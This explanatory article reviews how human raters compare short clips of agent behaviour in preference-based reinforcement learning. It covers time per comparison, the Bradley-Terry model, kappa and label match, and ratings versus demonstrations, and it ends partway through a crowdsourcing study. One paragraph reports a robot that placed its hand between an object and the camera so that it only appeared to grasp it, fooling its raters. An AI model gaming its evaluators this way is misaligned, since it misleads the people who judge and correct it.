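# Rater time, agreement and clip length when people compare recordings of agent behaviour

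## What does a rater do in a trajectory comparison study, and what can be measured?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays a video game, on people's choices between pieces of its behaviour. A person, the rater, watches two short recordings and says which is better. A program uses many such answers to fit a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, and the agent then trains to raise its score. The method suits goals that people can recognise but would struggle to write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg.

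Most research on the method concerns the algorithms. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, divide the training cycle into five steps and argue that researchers have neglected the step in which a person answers. Many papers replace the person with a synthetic labeller, a program that answers each comparison from the task's known reward and so makes no errors from fatigue or from misreading a clip. Most of what researchers know about human raters comes from side remarks and appendices, so it helps to know exactly what those raters were doing.

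### One round of the training loop

Reinforcement learning divides time into timesteps. At each one, the agent receives an observation, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and takes an action, such as a twist at each joint. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over a whole attempt, and a clip is a continuous stretch of one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) calls this stretch a segment, the usual technical term. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also gives a reward at every timestep, and the sum of the rewards within a clip is its partial return. In the preference-based version, the agent receives only the reward model's estimate of the reward.

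In each round of the 2017 system, the agent acted under its current policy, and the program stored the trajectories, cut clips from them and paired the clips. The program kept three reward models, each trained on a different sample of the answers so far. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent the rater those on which the three models' predictions differed most. After the rater answered, the program refitted the reward models, and the agent trained on their averaged score, which produced new behaviour to cut into clips. Google DeepMind (2017), in its announcement of the work, described acting, asking and fitting as parallel processes, so the agent does not wait for the rater.

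This procedure affects every measurement of the raters. A selection rule picks the pairs they see, and it can change how hard the comparisons are. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite an experiment in which one rule produced easier questions than another. The clips also change as training goes on. In the 2017 robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons showed an untrained network moving at random, while later clips came from a policy that had begun to learn, so an average over a whole run mixes the two.

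### The rater's seat in the 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm compared clips for most of the robotics tasks. One of the researchers did the comparisons for two of them, and the researchers made all the comparisons for novel behaviours such as a backflip. Each contractor received a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long.

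Contractors had instructions to pick the clip in which better things happen, and to judge only events they saw in it. Short task descriptions largely determined what counted as better. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the main criterion was whether a certain joint moved to the right, and if the two clips were roughly level on that, raters compared the height of the joint. Atari raters first played the game themselves for five minutes, because a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about. They had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, for instance how many lives it had left.

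Raters pressed one of the four arrow keys to answer left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie meant that both clips looked about the same. "Can't tell" meant that the rater did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate, and the Atari instructions asked people to use it sparingly. The program stored a left or right answer as full weight on the chosen clip and a tie as half the weight on each, and it discarded "can't tell" answers.

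Ties and "can't tell" answers need separate counts because a tie is a judgement about the behaviour, while "can't tell" mostly reflects what the rater could see or follow. In the pendulum task, for example, the instructions told contractors to expect many ties, where the pendulum had fallen over in both clips, and many "can't tells", where it had swung off the side of the screen.

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) kept the loop and the four answers but used a crowd of raters. Fifty people compared each pair of side-by-side videos of a simulated walker that had to stand, walk or run, and the majority answer became the label. Fifty answers per pair are expensive and are not needed for training, but agreement can only be measured when at least two people answer the same question.

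### From an answer to a reward

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. It works much like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other. Here the gap between two summed rewards gives the probability that a rater prefers one clip. With $\hat R(A)$ for the sum of predicted rewards over all the timesteps of clip A,

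$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

Suppose clip A has three timesteps with predicted rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and clip B has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The sums are 2 and 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks A. A gap of 3 between the sums would give 95%, and equal sums would give 50%.

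In fitting, the program adjusts the predicted rewards to make the raters' actual answers as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. A tie counts as half of each answer, so its penalty is smallest when the two clips' sums are equal, and each tie moves those sums closer together.

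The formula assumes that a rater adds up what happens in each clip, does not care whether the good part comes early or late, and makes fewer and fewer mistakes as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues doubted the last assumption because people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the pair. Their program therefore treated 10% of answers as random, which was a modelling assumption rather than a measured error rate. This lowers the 73% above to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 71%, and caps the prediction at 95%, however wide the gap.

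### Seconds for the rater, timesteps for the learner

The 2017 robotics clips all lasted 1.5 seconds. They contained 15 to 60 timesteps, because the simulations ran at 10 to 40 steps per second depending on the task. The Atari clips had 25 timesteps and lasted 1.7 seconds.

A clip's length in seconds limits what a rater can take in, while its length in timesteps determines how many predicted rewards the program must fit to a single answer of "left" or "right". Suppose raters watch 1.5-second clips in two tasks, with 15 timesteps per clip in the first and 60 in the second. If one clip's reward is 0.1 higher than the other's at each timestep, the total gap is 1.5 in the first task and 6 in the second. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that the rater will choose the better clip 82% of the time in the first task and 99.8% in the second, even though the clips last equally long. Fitting can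 shrink the rewards in the second task until the predictions match the raters' answers, but then a reward of 0.1 no longer means the same thing in the two tasks.

Papers on algorithms often state clip length only in timesteps. A "segment length of 50" is five seconds of video at 10 steps per second, but 1.25 seconds at 40. Readers also need the step rate, and the playback speed if it was changed, to work out how long the rater saw each clip. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, based their clip length on how long raters needed to judge.

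### Time and indifference

The simplest measure is seconds per comparison. A program can record the time from when a pair appears to when the rater presses a key, or a researcher can divide the length of a session by the number of answers. The second method gives higher figures because it includes time spent waiting. In the 2017 experiments, for example, the server sometimes ran out of clips, and the instructions told contractors to wait a minute and refresh the page. The average answer in those experiments took three to five seconds. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues argue that studies should record time as well as the number of labels, since a design that needs fewer answers may make each one harder to give.

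The indifference rate is the share of comparisons that raters answer with a tie. It depends on whether "can't tell" answers are counted. If 200 comparisons yield 36 ties and 20 "can't tells", the rate is 18% of all answers but 20% of those that reach the reward model. A majority vote also doesn't separate indifference from disagreement. If fifty people all press "tie" or split evenly between left and right, the pair has no clear winner, but only in the first case did anyone feel indifferent.

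### Agreement between raters

Raw agreement is the share of pairs of recordings on which two raters give the same answer. For larger groups, the usual method is to average the agreement of every possible pair of raters, as Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) describe in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a statistical guide for medical researchers. If 35 of 50 raters choose left and 15 choose right, the majority is 70%, but two raters drawn at random agree only 57% of the time. Researchers who report "70% agreement" should state whether they mean the size of the majority or the average agreement between pairs of raters.

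Some agreement comes free. Two people who ignored the clips and tossed coins would still coincide on half the pairs. Kappa takes this share out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means that the raters never differ. With 70% observed and 50% expected, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. Researchers often label the values between 0 and 1 using a scale by Landis and Koch. *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity* gives the scale's range for "fair" as 0.21 to 0.40 and for "moderate" as 0.41 to 0.60.

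Versions of kappa differ in how they calculate the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, in its original form, is for two raters. For each possible answer, it multiplies the two raters' rates of giving that answer, then adds up the products. Fleiss' kappa works for any number of raters. It pools all the answers, squares each answer's overall share, and adds up the squares. It suits crowd work, where different people see different pairs and it is hard to estimate how often each person gives each answer. Metcalf and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa for that kind of crowd.

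When raters can also answer "tie", the agreement expected by chance is no longer 50%, so the same raw agreement can reflect very different levels of agreement beyond chance. In the table, raw agreement stays at 70% and only the share of each answer changes. Chance agreement is calculated from the shares pooled across raters, as in Fleiss' kappa.

| Left / right / tie | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 70% raw agreement |
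|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 36% | 0.53 |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 66% | 0.12 |

The bottom row shows the pendulum problem again. When nearly every pair is a tie, raters agree most of the time just by pressing the key for a tie. Vanbelle and colleagues note that kappa can be near 0 even when raw agreement is 85%. This makes kappa hard to compare across tasks, and a low value may reflect the clips as much as the raters.

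In a small robotics study, a single unusual rater could also lower measured agreement considerably. In the guide's worked example, five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces, and Cohen's kappa, extended to five raters, is 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.67). One of the five called traces abnormal far more often than the others, and excluding that doctor raises average raw agreement from 73% to 88%.

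Metcalf and colleagues also scored each pair of clips separately, by how far the votes on it were from an even split. The scale is meant to run from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, but the published formula gives this range only if its constant divides rather than multiplies. Even clear majorities can score low. On a two-way vote, a 70 to 30 split scores about 0.19, and it takes an 80 to 20 split to reach 0.4, below which they call the preference weak.

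Self-consistency applies the same arithmetic to one person who sees the same pair twice. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether raters disagree because their preferences differ or because they answer inconsistently. Suppose two people have identical tastes, but each independently presses the wrong key one time in ten. They will agree on 82% of two-way comparisons (0.9² + 0.1²), and each will also repeat their own answer 82% of the time. If researchers measured only the agreement between the two people, the disagreements would look like differences of opinion.

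### Agreement with the task's reward

Label match is the share of human answers that match those of a synthetic labeller or an expert. Some papers report the share of mismatches instead. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), for example, gives mistake rates of 5% to 10% for its human annotators. Ties complicate this measure too, because a synthetic labeller declares a tie only when two partial returns are exactly equal. That happens fairly often in Atari games, where both clips may contain no points, but it never happened in the first round of Metcalf and colleagues' walker tasks. If a study includes human ties when the synthetic labeller declares none, every human tie counts as a mismatch, even where the difference in reward was too small for anyone to see.

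Kappa compares raters only with each other, so it cannot detect an error that they all make. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used robotics tasks whose standard reward functions subtract points for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. They removed this penalty because torque does not show in a video. Suppose they had kept it, and that in 20 of 100 pairs the faster robot received the lower reward because it used larger torques. Careful raters would all choose the faster robot in every pair, so their raw agreement would be 100% and their kappa 1, but their label match would be 80%.

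Camera angles can produce the same effect. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold it. More raters watching from the same camera would not have helped, and the researchers instead added visual cues for depth. Raters can also share a belief. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), one video that prepared raters for the task shifted their preferences significantly.

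Labels can be good even when raters agree only modestly. Two raters who each match the reward on 80% of two-way comparisons, and whose errors are independent, agree with each other only 68% of the time, a kappa of 0.36. If such raters agree much more often than that, they are probably making the same mistakes, which a majority vote will not remove.

A mismatch is not always the rater's fault either. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the 2017 instructions put standing upright ahead of speed. The task's own reward included a similar but less useful bonus. The agent that learned from people scored significantly higher on the task's reward than the agent that learned from the synthetic labeller.

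## How many seconds does a comparison take, and is it quicker than rating or demonstrating?

In the 2017 experiments, contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues report no spread and no breakdown by task. They put the human time for a whole experiment at 30 minutes to 5 hours, though their introduction starts the range at 15 minutes. Their wording suggests that they calculated these totals from the average time per comparison rather than timing them directly.

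The total times roughly fit the number of comparisons. At three to five seconds each, the 700 comparisons in a robotics run would take 35 to 58 minutes, and the 5,500 in an Atari run would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. The Atari total could therefore be five hours only if raters answered near the fast end of that range. In a footnote on costs, the researchers equate 5,000 Atari answers with about five hours of work, or 3.6 seconds each.

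The researchers worked at a similar pace when they taught the novel behaviours. Hopper learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, or under 4 seconds each. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.

Three later experiments timed people with less practice. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 20 people who had never seen the simulated robots each spent 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips and 30 minutes rating single clips. In the same year, five students from subjects unrelated to robotics taught Hopper the backflip, with about 5 minutes of labelling in a session of about 20 minutes. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), ten people judged the movements of a real robot arm, either by comparing two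 or by typing a comment on one.

In the table, "derived" marks every figure that comes from a division and does not appear in the source as a time per comparison.

| Source | Task | Clip length | Raters | Seconds per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated robots and Atari games | 1 to 2 s | Contractors | 3 to 5 |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Atari games, cost estimate | 1.7 s | Contractors | 3.6 (derived) |
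| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Hopper backflip | 1.5 s | The researchers | Under 4.0 (derived) |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Half-Cheetah on one leg | 1.5 s | The researchers | Under 4.5 (derived) |
| White and colleagues, 2024 | Cheetah, Swimmer and Hopper | 1 to 2 s | 20 novices | 6.9 (derived) |
| Student experiment, 2024 | Hopper backflip | Not given in seconds | 5 students | 1.5 or 3.0; with waiting, 6 or 12 (all derived) |
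| *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, 2024 | Real arm picking up a spoon | Whole trajectories | 10 people | About 1.13 times as long as a typed comment (derived) |

The student experiment gives two possible times per comparison because each student answered for two competing programs at once. Each program needed 100 answers, and the pairs from both were shuffled together so that students could not tell which program a pair came from. A comparison took 3 seconds if the 5 minutes cover the answers for one program, or 1.5 seconds if they cover both. At 1.5 seconds, students had little time to do more than glance at the clips.

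### Watching, deciding, pressing and waiting

To answer one comparison, a rater watches the clips, decides, presses a key and may have to wait for the next pair. Christiano and colleagues didn't time these steps separately, but the clip length limits how the time could have been divided. A rater who could watch both robotics clips at once needed 1.5 seconds to do so, which left between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds for everything else. A rater who watched them one after the other needed 3 seconds, which left 2 seconds at most. Watching could therefore take from about a third of the answer time to nearly all of it.

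If raters spend most of their time watching, only shorter clips or faster playback will speed them up much. If they spend most of it deciding, choosing pairs that differ clearly would help more.

Pressing a key is the shortest part of a comparison, but saving half a second per answer adds up to 46 minutes over an Atari run of 5,500 comparisons. The 2017 instructions recommended the arrow keys for working faster.

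How long raters wait depends on how the researchers connect them to the training program. In the student experiment, the program trained the agent for a while, saved a batch of ten pairs as short animations, and paused until the answers arrived. The students spent about 15 of their 20 minutes waiting while the agent trained, so the time per comparison is four times as high when calculated from the whole session as from labelling alone.

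The 2017 program kept training while its raters worked, and it needed fewer answers per hour as training went on. In the robotics tasks, the planned rate of questions had halved after two million timesteps. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and did not keep exactly to the plan. The researchers blame one contractor's unusual schedule for the irregular progress on Hopper. An Atari run took about a day of computing, so the five hours of human work could be spread over that day, but the rater had to be available at the right times.

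Waiting may also partly explain why White and colleagues' novices took 6.9 seconds per comparison when the contractors took three to five for clips of the same length. The 6.9 seconds is the length of a 30-minute session divided by the number of answers, so it includes any delays while the agent was training. Practice may also have played a part, since each novice made only about 260 comparisons, fewer than the contractors made for a task. It isn't possible to separate these explanations using the published figures, and a researcher planning a study with new raters should probably allow for the slower pace.

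### Are ratings quicker?

In White and colleagues' study, people gave ratings faster than comparisons. Each participant worked with one robot. Seven had Cheetah, seven had Swimmer (a jointed robot that moves through fluid) and six had Hopper. After watching sample videos of good and bad behaviour, everyone used both methods in random order, with a ten-minute break in between.

Participants gave an average of 14.03 ratings a minute, or one every 4.3 seconds, and 8.7 comparisons a minute, or one every 6.9 seconds. A comparison therefore took about 60% longer than a rating. In the Cheetah task, where the goal was to run to the right as fast as possible, it took more than twice as long. The researchers attributed this mainly to pairs of videos that looked very similar. It is easier to see that a robot is running well than to tell which of two good runners is faster.

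The average gap of 2.6 seconds is longer than the second clip, which lasted two seconds at most. So watching a second clip does not explain the whole gap, even if participants watched the clips one after the other. They probably also spent time replaying clips or weighing them against each other.

Participants in this study rated behaviour by choosing between only two classes, such as "good" and "bad", and a scale with more classes might take longer. One of the researchers tested scales of two to eight classes on Cheetah, with three training runs for each. Scales with three to seven classes produced better agents than scales with two or eight. The team suspects that people struggle to rate consistently with too many classes. They do not report how long the finer ratings took, so they have shown a speed advantage only for the two-class scale.

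Participants also found comparisons more demanding and felt more insecure and discouraged while making them, but they reported no overall preference between methods. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons for a different reason. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in the robotics tasks and for the novel behaviours, but they report this from experience and give no measurement. They did test scores against comparisons as training data, but they used a synthetic labeller that supplied each clip's exact partial return, so the test doesn't show which kind of answer people give more reliably. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, and neither method was consistently better in Atari.

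Scores might drift because, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out in their survey, a rater who judges a single clip tends to measure it against the agent's current behaviour. A few steps without falling may look good in the first ten minutes and poor an hour later, after the agent has learned to run. In a comparison, the other clip provides the standard. White and colleagues accept that tiredness and wandering attention could make ratings inconsistent, and leave measuring this to future work.

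The survey also describes comparisons as generally easier to give than ratings. White and colleagues found the opposite when people rated short clips as either good or bad. Their result is good evidence about speed and effort under those conditions, since the same people tried both methods with the same robot. It doesn't contradict the 2017 argument about consistency, because nobody in the study rated the same clip twice to test that. To settle the question, researchers would have to repeat some clips and pairs within a session, then measure how long each method takes and how consistently each person answers.

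### Are demonstrations quicker?

A person can show an agent what to do instead of judging its behaviour. With a robot arm, this often means holding the arm and guiding it through the movement, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching. White and colleagues write that asking for comparisons instead of demonstrations can save a great deal of human time, but they did not measure the time saved.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, measured effort instead of time. Their method starts from demonstrations, looks for what the person neglected to show, and fills the gap by asking them to choose between two movements that differ in that respect. For example, someone guiding a robot arm holding a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from a bystander.

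In a user study, 12 people compared simulated movements of a robot arm carrying coffee, then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about six kinds of workload. The researchers compared their scores with those of 12 different people who had guided a robot arm by hand in an earlier study.

| Workload score | Comparisons | Guiding the arm by hand | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
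| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Comparing clips was clearly less physical work. Physical demand, one of the six scores, accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in overall workload. Without it, the two methods differ by 2.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Merker and colleagues conclude that comparisons remove the physical effort, and they found no evidence that comparisons take more cognitive work than demonstrations. The second finding is weak because the groups were so small. A 95% confidence interval calculated from their reported test extends from comparisons being about 9 points harder to demonstrations being about 15 points harder. The two groups also came from different studies, so differences between the people could have affected the scores.

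The scores may also favour comparisons because they come from versions of the task in which people received explanations from the program about what to pay attention to. The people who guided the arm received explanations too, so the groups were fairly matched in that respect. But explanations significantly reduced the workload within the comparison group, and most studies of comparisons give no such help with each question. People who make ordinary comparisons may therefore find the work more tiring than these participants did.

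Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, looked at a wider range of ways to teach a machine, including labels, rewards and punishments, demonstrations and critiques. They found that cognitive load and usability differed significantly between types of interaction. This is a reason to measure each method's load separately rather than assume that a method with short answers is easy.

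For some tasks, people can't practically give a demonstration. Most people can recognise a backflip by a one-legged robot, but nobody could demonstrate one without at least learning to control the robot's joints.

### Typing a comment

In the robot-arm study, the arm had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on a stove. Participants gave 20 answers with each of two methods. In one, they watched two trajectories and chose the better one. In the other, they watched one trajectory and typed what should change, for instance that the arm should stay farther from the stove. Half of the participants made the comparisons first.

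Typed comments took 11.3% less time per answer, including the typing. Participants watched only half as many movements, which apparently saved more time than the typing added. The result probably would not carry over to the 2017 tasks, because skipping a 1.5-second clip saves less time than skipping a whole movement of a real arm. In those tasks, a rater could watch both clips and answer before most people had typed a sentence.

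The participants perceived a much larger difference in time than the measured difference. Nine of the ten rated the typed method satisfactory for time efficiency, while only one rated comparisons satisfactory. For convenience, eight rated comparisons satisfactory and six rated the typed method satisfactory. Researchers who ask people which method is quicker may therefore not learn how long each one takes.

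### Why seconds per answer are not enough

Total human time depends on both the time per answer and the number of answers the program needs. In White and colleagues' study, people could give 1.6 ratings in the time one comparison took. Ratings therefore take less total time if the program needs fewer than 1.6 times as many ratings as comparisons.

A choice between two clips and a choice between "good" and "bad" both carry at most one bit of information, but ratings let the program compare clips that the rater never saw together. If someone calls ten clips good and ten bad, these 20 answers imply 100 comparisons, because each good clip beats each bad one. But they don't rank the ten good clips against each other. This may not matter early in training, when most behaviour is clearly bad, but later the program has to tell good from slightly better. White and colleagues suggest starting with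 ratings and then refining the reward with comparisons.

They also tested the two methods with equal human time, which avoids having to weigh one kind of answer against the other. Agents did about as well on Cheetah after 30 minutes of ratings as after 30 minutes of comparisons, and as well or better on Swimmer. The evidence is thin because there were only seven people per robot, and one Cheetah participant trained an agent that failed badly with ratings. Ratings had a clearer advantage among the best three participants for each robot, but the researchers picked those three after seeing the results.

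Each typed comment took less time, and over 20 answers the participants gave significantly higher marks to the behaviour that the program learned from the comments. The quicker answers were also more informative, at least for these ten people and this one task.

Christiano and colleagues report that their 2017 experiments, in which people compared short clips, used about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier experiments by Akrour and others, in which people judged whole trajectories. The 2017 experiments took less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison must have been more than ten times as fast. The 2017 tasks were also much more complex, so this does not show that short clips are more efficient for the same task.

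Errors also increase the rater time needed to collect the same amount of information. In Atari, the 2017 agents trained on human answers often performed about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from a synthetic labeller. At that rate, 5,500 human answers were as useful as 3,300 synthetic ones. If the human answers took five hours, raters spent 3.3 seconds per answer, or 5.5 seconds for the equivalent of one error-free answer. The gap between human and synthetic answers may come partly from inconsistency between contractors and from their uneven schedules, as well as from mistakes.

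A program can also learn more from the same number of answers if it chooses its questions well, and timing each answer would not measure this gain. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, questions that targeted gaps in the demonstrations led to 13% more reward after five answers than the standard way of choosing pairs. Their human participants, who gave ten answers per task with either method, also taught the program significantly more when it asked the targeted questions.

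The value of saving rater time depends on a project's other costs. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that five hours of labelling for an Atari game cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost $25. They argued that reducing the number of comparisons further would save little, since computing already cost nearly as much as labelling. That argument would be less convincing for a task that only surgeons or pilots can judge, because they earn much more than the minimum wage.

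### Does a quick answer mean a strong preference?

A choice of "left" does not show whether the rater thought the left clip was much better or only slightly better. Response time could show this, with no extra work for the rater, if people answer faster when their preference is stronger. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) explains that psychologists have found this tendency in other kinds of choices.

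The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence for one option or the other and answers once the evidence reaches a threshold. The better one option is, the faster the evidence builds up in its favour. Let $u$ be the difference in value between the options and $a$ the threshold, with the noise fixed at a standard level. Then the chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

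$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2au}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

With a threshold of 2, a difference of 0.25 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better option and an average decision time of 3.7 seconds. A difference of 1 gives 98% and 1.9 seconds, and a difference of 2 gives 99.97% and 1.0 second. When the difference rises from 1 to 2, the decision time falls by nearly half, but the choices barely change because people already pick the better option almost every time. Decision time is therefore most useful for easy comparisons, where the choice reveals little about the size of the difference.

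The first formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula. In this model, if a choice of the better option counts as +1 and a choice of the worse one as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals $u/a$. A program can therefore estimate differences in value with simple linear regression. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops a training method in which small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned reward. However, no method can recover the strength of a preference from response times that do not depend on it.

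Real answer times include more than the decision, because some people are slower than others and some questions take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this problem by using only the order of the times, and only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person. This way, a quick rater's times aren't compared with a slow rater's. If one rater took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 over another, the method treats the first preference as probably stronger.

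With simulated choices and response times, the method matched a standard Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. It did not work with real response times from MultiPref, a collection of text comparisons by 227 crowd workers, where they were not a useful signal of preference strength. The workers had also answered questions about why they made each choice and how strong it was, and the researchers suspect that these questions hid any link between time and preference.

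The same method did work when the program ranked comparisons from the same data by how closely four workers agreed on them. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test was then 3.0 percentage points higher than the standard model's, so the failure seems to lie in the recorded times rather than the method. Even the workers' own statements of whether their preference was slight or clear gave a gain of only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

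Kaufmann and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated robots, including Half-Cheetah and Swimmer, but no people took part, so these experiments do not test answer time on clips. The program based the strength of each preference on the difference in simulated rewards.

Clips could be a fairer test than text of whether similar options take longer to compare. In the 2017 setup, raters pressed one key and answered no further questions, and all the clips in a task had the same length, so no comparison took longer because there was more to read. White and colleagues found that comparisons took especially long in Cheetah, where the clips were very similar, which is consistent with this. But that result is an average over whole sessions, and they did not publish a test of whether the more similar pairs within a session took longer.

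Clips can also make response time a misleading measure of preference strength. A rater cannot react to a robot's stumble before it happens, however obvious the preference is afterwards. A stumble at the start of a clip would therefore allow a faster answer than one a second later, and look like a stronger preference. Raters can also answer quickly when they have no preference, for example by pressing the key for a tie as soon as they see that two pendulums have both fallen over. Kaufmann and colleagues' method leaves out ties, which avoids this error but also discards the clearest cases of a small difference.

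Researchers could test directly whether raters answer faster when the partial returns of the two clips differ more. They would need to time each answer and analyse each rater separately, which would require little new equipment. They would also need to note when the decisive event happens in each clip, so that they don't mistake a quick answer to an early stumble for a sign of strong preference.

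## How far do raters agree with each other and with the task's true score?

Metcalf and colleagues had fifty raters judge each pair of recordings of a simulated walker learning to stand, walk or run, and also trained agents on the answers. Their study therefore shows both how far the raters agreed and how useful their answers were for training.

In the first round of questions, the raters agreed hardly better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1, but kappa rose to 0.45 by the last round. The agents that learned from the crowd performed as well as those that learned from a synthetic labeller until the last round, when they fell behind, even though more agreement should mean better training data.

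### Fifty answers to every pair

The 2,033 raters, in 46 countries, came from an internal crowdsourcing platform at Apple, where the researchers worked. They gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 in total, with individual counts ranging from 1 to 1,897.

Each agent trained for 500,000 timesteps. From step 10,000 to step 190,000, the program regularly sent 200 pairs of clips to the crowd. The researchers dropped every pair for which most raters answered "can't tell", at most 27 per round, and fitted the reward model to 100 of the rest.

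The agent had no information about its task until step 10,000, so the same 200 pairs of clips could be used for standing, walking and running. For each task, the crowd judged which clip in a pair was the better example. Differences between the tasks in that round therefore cannot come from the clips.

On the 173 remaining pairs, the crowd's label matched the synthetic labeller's 71% of the time for stand, 75% for walk and 58% for run. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the labels match more often on easier tasks. The low rate for run, the hardest task for the agent, fits that conclusion. Stand, the easiest, had a lower rate than walk, but a four-point gap on 173 pairs could easily be chance.

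The mismatch rates of 25% to 42% are well above the mistake rates of 5% to 10% in the 2018 Atari experiments, but they include human ties, which all count as mismatches here. If the crowd had called a tie on 20% of the pairs, for example, a 58% match rate would mean that it picked the higher-scoring clip in 73% of the pairs where it chose one.

However, these results come from a vote among fifty people, and a single rater would probably do worse. If each rater independently picks the better of two clips 60% of the time, a majority of fifty will pick it about 90% of the time. Studies that collect one answer per pair don't get that benefit.

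To see what the two kappa values mean in votes, start with the observed agreement on a single pair of clips:

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters and $n_{ij}$ is the number who gave answer $j$ to pair $i$. Suppose raters use "left", "right" and "tie" equally often across the whole round, so chance agreement is 33%. If the fifty votes on each pair split 28, 12 and 10, agreement is 40% and kappa is 0.10. A kappa of 0.45 requires a split of about 39, 8 and 3. The change from the first round to the last is therefore roughly equivalent to going from a bare majority of raters choosing the most common answer to four in five choosing it.

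### Agreement rose while the agents fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues measured each agent by its normalized return, which is its score on the task's own reward divided by the score of an agent trained directly on that reward. A value of 1 means the two agents did equally well.

| Stage of training | Source of the answers | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps after the first round | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
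| 20,000 steps after the first round | Synthetic labeller | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Synthetic labeller | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Synthetic labeller | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After the first round, when agreement was lowest, agents trained on the crowd's labels outperformed those trained on synthetic labels on all three tasks. Both labellers had answered the same pairs, so the difference must have come from the labels. Metcalf and colleagues attribute it to ties. People could answer that they saw no difference, but the synthetic labeller picks a winner even when two walkers flail about almost equally badly, and the reward model gives that answer the same weight as any other.

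(The values near 1 for run don't mean that those agents ran well. An agent needs longer to learn running than standing, even from the true reward, so at this stage all of them were probably still poor.)

Over the whole period up to the last round, the crowd's agents and the synthetic labeller's agents performed about equally well. After that round the synthetic labeller's agents did better, most of all on stand. On these averages, the crowd's agents still improved on walk and run, but by less than the synthetic labeller's agents, and they hardly improved on stand.

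### Did the choices get harder or easier?

Metcalf and colleagues list among their main findings that people's answers stop guiding the agent because its behaviour becomes harder to judge as it comes closer to the target. But when they discuss agreement in the same paper, they write that the choices seem to become easier during training, possibly because more pairs contain one clip that is plainly better.

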